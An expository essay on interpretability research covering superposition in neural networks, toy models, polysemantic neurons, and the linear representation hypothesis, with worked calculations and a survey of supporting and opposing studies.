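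The case for clean neurons in language models is only weeks old and comes mainly from one company. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure. A much lower result would make the 2026 finding much less surprising, but it would not affect Bau's 2017 finding.

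## Storing more features than there are neurons

Olah's team explained the disputed car circuit as a case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. The idea does not depend on that circuit, and much of it was predictable from geometry and signal processing that are older than interpretability research.

### How many directions fit

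Two unit vectors pointing in random directions in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/m. The expected squared dot product is therefore 1/m, and its square root gives the typical size.

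Much larger values are very rare. The probability that the dot product exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). Among N random vectors there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so we expect less than one pair to exceed ε as long as

N ≤ exp(mε²/4).

With m = 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, which keeps every pair of directions within six degrees of a right angle, this guarantees room for about 72 billion directions. Only 10,000 could be exactly perpendicular in the same space.

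Exponential growth doesn't always mean many directions, though. With m = 1,000 and the same ε, the formula guarantees only 12 directions, fewer than the 1,000 perpendicular ones. Allowing dot products up to 0.2 raises the guarantee to 22,000. Careful arrangement can fit more directions than random choice, but a layer still needs either many dimensions or some tolerance for overlap to store many more features than it has neurons.

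The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), a more general result of this kind, shows that any N points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to log N with the distances between them nearly unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites it as one of two mathematical reasons to find superposition plausible. The other is compressed sensing, which deals with recovering the information.

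### Why the features must be rare

Suppose k features are active at strength 1 in a layer with m dimensions, each along its own random direction. A dot product with one of those directions gives that feature's value plus k − 1 small errors, which typically add up to about √((k − 1)/m). In 1,000 dimensions, the total error is about 0.1 when 11 features are active and 0.5 when 251 are, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature is present. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the number the layer could represent.

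Compressed sensing made this precise in the mid-2000s. If only k of the n numbers in a list are nonzero, roughly k log(n/k) measurements are enough to recover the whole list. For 50 nonzero numbers out of 100,000, that is about 380 measurements, times a constant factor. The standard recovery methods search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements, but a network layer applies only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity, so the theory gives an upper limit on what a layer could recover.

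Elhage and colleagues use that limit to show that if every feature is active a fixed fraction p of the time, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, rather than exponentially. The number of active features, k, is then about pn, so it rises with the total number of features, n, and the layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to n × p × log(1/p). Ignoring the constant factor, the limit is about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1 per cent of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1 per cent of the time.

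### Earlier sums of vectors

In 1990, Paul Smolensky was already storing structured information by adding overlapping vectors. In his scheme, each role in a sentence, such as subject or verb, has a vector, and so does each word that might fill it. The network multiplies each role vector by the vector of its word and adds all the products into a single pattern. Taking a dot product with the subject role's vector recovers the word in that role exactly if the role vectors are perpendicular. If they overlap, the result also includes parts of the other words' vectors, and recall gradually worsens as the network stores more. Later work on superposition examines this interference, but Smolensky designed the storage scheme himself rather than discovering it in a trained network.

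Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found something like superposition in trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They argued in a 2018 paper that the vector for a word like "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses: a piece of clothing, a drawn match, the act of fastening. To test this, they replaced every occurrence of two unrelated words in a body of text with one made-up word and trained new embeddings. The made-up word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. They then described every word's 300-dimensional vector as a sum of a few directions from a shared list of about 2,000. They chose the length of that list themselves, so it does not measure how many directions the embeddings contain. Elhage and colleagues know of no reference to superposition in artificial networks earlier than this paper.

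The 1986 chapter on distributed representations is a less clear precursor. Anthropic has since separated two ideas within the term, composition and superposition, which generalise differently. A layer might have to identify 16 objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons can do this by composition, which also works for new combinations of shape and colour. Four on-off neurons can do it too, by giving each object its own binary code, but then no single neuron has a meaning. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's point about chimpanzees and gorillas relies on similar things having similar patterns, which is closer to composition.

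### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted an unambiguous case of superposition, so they built a network whose true features they knew. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n. The network then tries to rebuild the list using the same matrix:

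x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two such directions. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²,

summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Earlier work had already shown that without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions represents only the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Representing a feature lowers the loss of a linear network, but every overlap between two feature directions raises it. Once all m dimensions are in use, adding another feature always increases the loss overall.

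To see what ReLU changes, take five features and two dimensions, and point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other pairs have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31),

and ReLU turns this into (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). The two largest errors were negative, so ReLU removed them at no cost. A negative offset b can remove the other two. With directions about 20 per cent longer and b = −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). But a feature active at strength 0.5 would then come out as 0.28, so training has to find a compromise.

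The main alternatives to the pentagon are to keep only two features, at right angles, or to keep four features as two opposite pairs. Opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so when one member of a pair is active, ReLU sets the other's output to zero. The table compares the three arrangements for equally important features that are each active a small fraction p of the time, so two are almost never active together. In all three, the directions have unit length and b = 0.

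| Arrangement | Features kept | Where the error comes from | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 2 | Three missing features | 1.00p |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | One missing feature | 0.33p |
| Pentagon | 5 | Overlap between neighbours | 0.32p |

Packing reduces the loss by about two thirds. The pentagon only just beats the pairs, but a small negative offset increases its lead.

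The ranking depends on the features being rare. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the pentagon's output is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), so the largest value is for feature 2, which is inactive. Two features in an opposite pair cancel out when they are equally active. These errors matter more when features are active together more often.

Training produced the same arrangements. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

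Someone who knew compressed sensing should have thought it likely that the model would pack in the extra features in some way, because the data were sparse by design, the loss rewarded recovering the features, and ReLU could filter out small errors. Knowing only linear networks, a reader would have expected the model to drop the extra features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was not a new idea and presented the demonstration as their contribution.

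### Sharp changes and regular shapes

The details were harder to predict from the theory. As sparsity or importance changed, features seemed to jump between being absent, sharing dimensions with other features, and having a dimension to themselves, rather than sliding gradually into superposition. Elhage and colleagues compared this to a phase change, like water freezing.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep only the more important feature, or store both in opposite directions. With unit weights and equally important features, a short calculation shows that storing both is better whenever the features are active less than 57 per cent of the time. If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16 per cent. The loss of each option changes smoothly, but the better option switches abruptly where the two loss curves cross.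 This jump looks natural once someone has listed the options, but listing them is much easier after seeing the result.

Some of the sharpness also depends on the set-up. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, an outside researcher whose comments appear with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly, without offsets, and found that one of the transitions is smooth. He also found another solution, in which both features point the same way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the phase diagrams but found they look quite different with other activation functions.

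The shapes were stranger. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. In an opposite pair, each feature gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, each gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. The fractions could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. The network had divided its 30 dimensions into small separate spaces, and the features in each formed a regular shape.

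When features are equally important and only one is active at a time, minimizing the loss becomes a version of the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. Its solutions include many of the same shapes. Anyone who had worked this out beforehand could have predicted at least some of them, but nobody seems to have done so.

Reactions published with the paper are better evidence of surprise than accounts written later. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was at least partly specific to their toy model. When Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the results, the team replied that some findings had been quite surprising and that the replication made a bug less likely.

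The team also recorded their view that superposition, and the mixture of dedicated and shared neurons, would probably carry over to real networks. They thought a link with adversarial examples, the tiny changes to an input that fool a network, might carry over too. In the toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They were much less certain that the geometry would carry over. That caution seems right, because the regular shapes need features that are equally common and equally important. When one feature in the five-feature network was made rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

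### Mixed neurons without packing

Superposition and polysemantic neurons are easy to confuse. The pentagon network shows superposition, but its two hidden units are not meaningful neurons. No nonlinearity acts on them, so rotating all five feature directions together does not change the output. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, features began to line up with neurons. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but some represented several when features were rarer, and one network could contain both kinds of neuron.

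If a layer has more features than neurons and each feature affects at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But mixed neurons don't prove that a layer has more features than neurons. They can also appear when it has far fewer, because the features may be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons, like the rotated cats and cars.

A neuron can also come to represent several features by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features, where every feature could have its own neuron. Before training, random weights already tie each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. If two features start out tied most strongly to the same neuron, training can strengthen both connections, and a penalty on activity, or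 noise, can keep them in place. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting at the same neuron. About five pairs should do so, even though the network has ten times as many neurons as it needs. Training may still separate some of these pairs. Lecomte's team established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

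Other neurons look mixed because of what they calculate. One way for a network to multiply two numbers is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A neuron that helps approximate the first term responds when either x or y is large. Approximating that term is its only function, and the problem has only two features, but a researcher who varied one input at a time might call the neuron polysemantic.

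Words with several meanings cause a similar confusion. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may simply detect the word, though it appears to mix two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that this distorts common measures of superposition, and that earlier studies had not examined whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. This complicates the field's history because Arora's evidence came from words with several senses. His test with made-up words largely avoids this problem, because he knew which two vectors should add up.

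A convincing demonstration of superposition in a real network would therefore have to count features. By the survey's criteria, it would need to show directions that are not perpendicular and state a method that recovers more features than the layer has dimensions. A collection of labelled neurons cannot meet these criteria. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations using a long learned list of directions. The accuracy of the measurement depends on the assumption that those directions are the network's own features.

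### Looking for superposition in language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known search for superposition in real language models. It used sparse probes to study seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer to detect a feature, but a sparse probe can use only k of them. If k = 1 works, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature. If the probe needs several neurons, the feature may be spread across them.

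The researchers expected superposition in the early layers because, in theory, features that never occur together are the easiest to store in superposition. These models receive "social security" as two separate pieces, although the phrase means something that neither word does alone. A model has to recognise far more such phrases than it has neurons, but only one can end at any given point in a text, so the features that mark them never occur together.

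Gurnee's team probed for 21 compound phrases and found many neurons that separated a phrase almost perfectly from its component words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each also responded, sometimes more strongly, to other things. Those other things differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the team observed. The team believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

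They also looked for evidence of packing in the weights. In an idealised model of packed phrases, neurons need large input weights and large negative offsets to filter out interference. The first quarter of the layers in the Pythia models showed this pattern much more strongly than the rest. This supports the theory only moderately, because a neuron that detected only "social" followed by "security" would also need a negative offset so that neither word alone could activate it.

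The bigger gap in the evidence is that twenty-one phrases are far fewer than the neurons in a layer, so the claim that features outnumber neurons depends on how many other phrases the model probably recognises. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a probe which needs several neurons may have found a combination of simpler features. For example, a model could recognise living female footballers with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". The probe would need all three neurons, even though each has one clear meaning.

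The same study found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, mostly in the middle layers. One responded to French text. Setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French by 8 per cent and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The toy model would lead one to expect this pattern of dedicated neurons for broad and important features and shared neurons for rare and specific ones.

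Another prediction from 2022 has less support so far. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In the audits behind his 2026 essay, Cammarata found that neurons were about equally readable in dense and mixture-of-experts models. Readability does not directly measure superposition, so the prediction may still be right.

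The toy model also predicts which features should share a neuron. When it has enough dimensions, it uses perpendicular directions for features that occur together and allows interference between features that rarely do. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would fit this prediction well. The "diy" neuron fits Cammarata's recursive generalization more naturally. But the toy model can also place related features close together when it has too few dimensions, so a few examples of either kind aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

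### Storing is easier than computing

The pentagon network only has to store features and reconstruct them. Layers in real networks also have to compute new features, and errors that are harmless in storage can build up when each layer works on the noisy output of the previous layer.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can do it exactly for 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, a network with 40 neurons learned to compute approximate absolute values for more than 40 of them. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features.

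Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of tasks, the number of features a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its number of neurons. The number it can merely represent may grow exponentially. The intuition for the limit is that each computed feature needs some information of its own in the weights, and a network of n neurons has only about n² weights.

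Toy experiments can also make packed computation look easier than it is. One small network, introduced by Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025, appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to an unintended effect of a noisy connection around the neurons. The connection mixed the inputs, so each target output contained small amounts of the other features, and the network did better by fitting that mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

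Interference is also why Linsefors expects well-trained models that are using close to their full capacity to pack features only in the vector that carries information between layers. In transformers, the design behind most language models, this vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Linsefors adds that correcting the errors in packed neurons would probably not be worthwhile, and that an experimental method for splitting a network's weights into components found fewer active components than neurons in the neuron layers.

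Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs much more compression, and the dimensions of GPT-2 support this. The 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 study all write to a vector of 1,600 numbers, which makes 192 neurons per dimension. The neurons don't all need to convey separate information at the same time, but their directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap in the residual stream is almost mathematically certain. Experiments are still needed to determine how many distinct features the overlapping directions carry.

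Overlap would also make weights harder to interpret. If two features have slightly overlapping directions, the weights will appear to connect them even when the connection does nothing useful. Anthropic had earlier seen many connections in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, and suspected that they were by-products of overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that nobody had yet been able to identify specific examples in a trained transformer and connect them to its performance. They trained a one-layer model to make that possible.

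Linsefors can be right even though language models know more facts than they have neurons, because each neuron has hundreds or thousands of weights and a fact can be spread over many of them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how to build a layer that stores facts, such as the capital of France, without any training. They start from random weights and calculate the rest with a formula. A fact counts as stored if the layer's output has a higher dot product with the right answer than with any other, so the layer can tolerate a lot of interference. Storing F facts takes a number of weights proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate, and earlier studies found that trained language models come close to it.

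The construction shows that knowing more facts than there are neurons is not by itself evidence of having more features than neurons, but it doesn't show that trained models store facts this way. Neurons with random input weights would appear to respond to many unrelated inputs, unlike the interpretable neurons that Shone and Dunlap found to be involved in recalling facts.

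## Concepts as directions in activation space

The theory of superposition assumes that a network's features are directions. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is now widespread in interpretability research. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family", and some of these hypotheses were much more likely than others to prove true.

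### Reading, writing and "all"

The mildest claim concerns reading: a dot product with some direction measures how strongly a concept is present. Another concerns writing: moving the activations along that direction changes the model's output as if the concept itself had changed. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives simple formulas for both. If h is the activation vector, b a constant offset and v a direction of length 1, the amount of the concept is

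a = (h − b) · v,

and to change that amount to a′, a researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + (a′ − a)v.

If h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the amount is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Raising it to 5 means adding 3v to h, which gives (3.8, 3.4). The amount of a different concept, along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), stays at 1. If concepts are directions, people can measure and change them separately with simple arithmetic like this.

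Neither claim specifies how many concepts work this way. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two answers. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong hypothesis is that all or the vast majority are. The strong version is easier to refute, because a few clear exceptions would be enough. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version deserves to be called a hypothesis, because its defenders can always reply that an exception was not one of the "some".

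### Reasons to expect directions

Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast for the weak version, but the reasons to expect it were public long before 2022. A neuron takes the dot product of its input with its weights before applying any nonlinearity, so the next layer can use a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, while a feature encoded nonlinearly would need extra computation first. A language model's last step is also linear. It takes the dot product of the final activation vector with a vector for each word in the vocabulary, so the information that distinguishes one next word from another must be linearly readable by then.

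There was also a famous precedent. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a recurrent language model,

king − queen ≈ man − woman.

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender, and adding that direction to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". How well this worked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, completed 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

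A forecaster who knew all this had good reason to expect that larger models would represent some concepts as directions, and that many other concepts would have no such direction. If the forecaster gave a 95 per cent probability to the weak version of the claim, that some concepts have directions, its confirmation carried only 0.07 bits of surprisal.

### Linking reading to writing

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove theorems about it. A language model turns a context x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Comparing two words gives

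log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference between two word vectors therefore always measures the relative probability the model gives the two words. This holds by construction, even in an untrained model, so it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing many pairs. Park and colleagues count the concept male→female as linear in word space if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way. If they do, one direction measures gender for every pair, up to a positive scale factor.

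Changing a concept in a model's activations depends on the context vectors, which represent the input text. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" differ in gender, but not in concepts that can vary independently of it, such as the language of the next word. Park and colleagues prove that if the differences between the vectors for all such pairs share a direction, adding that direction makes the female word more likely without affecting the choice between English and French.

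The reading and writing directions belong to different spaces, and training does not fix the angles in either. If someone multiplies the first coordinate of every word vector by ten and divides the first coordinate of every context vector by ten, every prediction stays the same but the angles between word vectors change. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a new way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which independent concepts such as gender and language are perpendicular. They estimate it as

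⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. Under a causal inner product, the reading and writing directions for a concept coincide.

In experiments on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Park and colleagues found that differences between matched words were more parallel to the concept's direction than differences between random words. This held for gender, translation and plurals, among others, but not for the relation between a whole and its parts. The finding that some concepts have perpendicular directions is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.016.

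The definitions also cover only some concepts. They require pairs of single words that differ in just one respect, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal".

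### A derivation from next-word prediction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Yibo Jiang and colleagues offered an explanation for why training would produce shared directions, which these definitions don't provide. They assumed a simplified world in which hidden yes-or-no concepts link each context to its next word. In that world, the usual training objective and gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions together favour linear representations.

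A simplified argument shows where the linearity comes from. Suppose that switching a context from male to female changes the log odds between any two next words by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the context. By the formula above, the change in λ must then have a fixed dot product with γ(y) − γ(y′) for every pair of words. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, these differences normally span every dimension, so only one vector has all the required dot products. The switch from male to female must therefore shift λ by that vector in every context.

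The derivation depends mostly on the premise that concepts don't interact, but real concepts do. For example, switching a story from past to present tense changes the odds of "was" against "is" in the narration, but much less inside a quotation. The derivation also covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for that. The weak version was easy to predict, but its success in the middle of the network went beyond what the mathematics supported.

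### Maps, dates and truth

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines. They trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations, then tested the probes on other names. For places around the world, a linear probe on the largest model accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a nonlinear probe did little better.

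Many readers found it striking that a model trained only on text contains a map, but later work made this less surprising. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied simple word vectors, which are trained only on how often words occur near each other. Linear probes could also read historical years from these vectors, and the main directions for US states varied smoothly across the map. Places that are close together tend to appear in the same texts, so the counts of words occurring together already contain much of the map.

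Anyone could have run this comparison before 2023, because the methods were a decade old. It makes the map much less surprising, but it does not show how much accuracy a large model adds, because the two studies used different names.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in models' activations that separated true statements from false ones. They used simple statements, including about 1,500 of the form "The city of Paris is in France". Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, which makes it less likely that they had only picked up facts about cities. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true, and the reverse, by intervening on its activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes what they found as a general "truth direction", and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) cites such results as support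 for the linear hypothesis.

The truth direction later turned out to need a companion. Some probes failed on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Italy". In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this to a two-dimensional pattern, which can be simplified as follows:

| Statement | Activations | Dot product with (1, 1) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
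| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly but is useless for negated ones. Training on both kinds leads to (1, 0), which separates true from false statements whether they are affirmative or negated. With this correction, Bürger's team classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. The result is consistent with the claim that a concept can be read from a direction in activation space, but the first direction that works on a data set may not be the one for the concept.

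Other facts have no known linear representation. Jack Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a linear map could turn a model's activations for a country into those for its capital, but failed for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to work when the two names often appeared together in the training data. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure.

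### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the best-known challenge to the strong version in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. By their definition, a two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation can split it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, since each can vary without the other. The days of the week, which lie around a circle in calendar order, were among the best candidates for an irreducible feature.

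Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day d at an angle of d × 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4 degrees per day:

(cos(360°d/7), sin(360°d/7)).

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Adding k days means rotating by 51.4k degrees. Four days after Friday, for example, is a rotation of 205.7 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The new coordinates are

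(−0.90)(−0.90) − (−0.43)(−0.43) ≈ 0.62,
(−0.90)(−0.43) + (−0.43)(−0.90) ≈ 0.78,

which is Tuesday. On a straight line, 4 + 4 would give 8 and the network would have to subtract 7. On a circle, the week wraps round by itself.

Dot products can still identify a day on the circle. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Finding a day's position in the week takes two dot products. The circle therefore contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that linear methods can read it. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

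Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

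At least one of the better models uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" in steps: August is 8, 6 + 8 = 14, and 14 becomes February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, the model never answered with a month. It gave the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model had computed the sum.

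The circle itself was also more predictable than it looked. Karkada and colleagues showed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the gap between them. In a table of co-occurrences with that symmetry, the strongest patterns are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Simple word vectors have the same circle. It remains even when all co-occurrences between months are removed, because words like "ski" and "beach" still indicate the season. This explanation came after the discovery, so it wasn't a prediction, but it suggests that the circle is not specific to large models.

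### Curves and onions

Researchers have since reported many other curved shapes, called feature manifolds. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a helix for numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a curve that a model uses to place line breaks in text. Historical years also lie on a curve, although linear probes can read them. Karkada and colleagues explain that the curve consists of waves of different frequencies, and that a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the underlying shape is curved.

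A smooth curve also doesn't show that the points between the examples mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

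Activations for prompts that were ambiguous between two days did not fill the gaps in the ring either. They mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days but moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Days are discrete, so continuous properties such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

All these shapes still fit inside a small flat subspace. The "onion" representations that Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 do not. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The networks stored each position at a different magnitude. With a separate direction e for each item, a sequence A, B, C might become

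h = e_A + 0.1e_B + 0.01e_C.

To recover the second item, one finds the largest component, subtracts it and looks at what remains. A dot product with e_B gives 1 if B came first, 0.1 if it came second and 0.01 if it came third. No single threshold can isolate "B came second", because 0.1 lies between the other two values.

This is a clearer exception than the circle, but a narrower one, because only the smallest networks relied entirely on magnitudes and larger ones also had linear representations. Csordás's result shows that training can produce a nonlinear code, but it does not show that large language models often use one.

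### The case against the strong version

Smith doubts both the strong hypothesis and the assumption that each direction has one meaning people can understand, for reasons that do not depend on any particular shape. Together, the two claims imply that a long enough catalogue of directions would describe a model completely. It is unclear whether "dog" is one simple concept or a combination of breeds. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but a catalogue that is too large could list all nine combinations and obscure how the model works.

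The deeper objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knew something without having any part that represents it. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because a long search through possible games favoured it. The program may have a variable for the choice but none for the reason. Representations also can't all be explained by further representations. Finding a direction for "Arabic" does little to explain how the network recognises Arabic, which is what needed explaining.

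In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter reported testing steering at scale with colleagues and finding that many concepts did not respond well, which weakens the writing claim too. The commenter also argued that existing methods could not distinguish between the strong hypothesis being false and its being true with features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that the hypothesis would be weakened by a mechanism that clearly did something but made no sense in terms of separate directions, and cited the circles. Another commenter defended directions by arguing that a yes-or-no decision has a boundary, and a flat boundary has exactly one direction perpendicular to it. That is a good reason to expect directions where networks make such decisions, but little reason to expect them in everything else networks compute.

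Smith later wrote that the post should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He also thought the view had been extremely widespread when he wrote the post, though rarely spelled out, and had since become much less common. The post is a rare example of doubt recorded at a known date by someone inside the field, but it appeared three months after the paper on circles, so it did not predict the circles.

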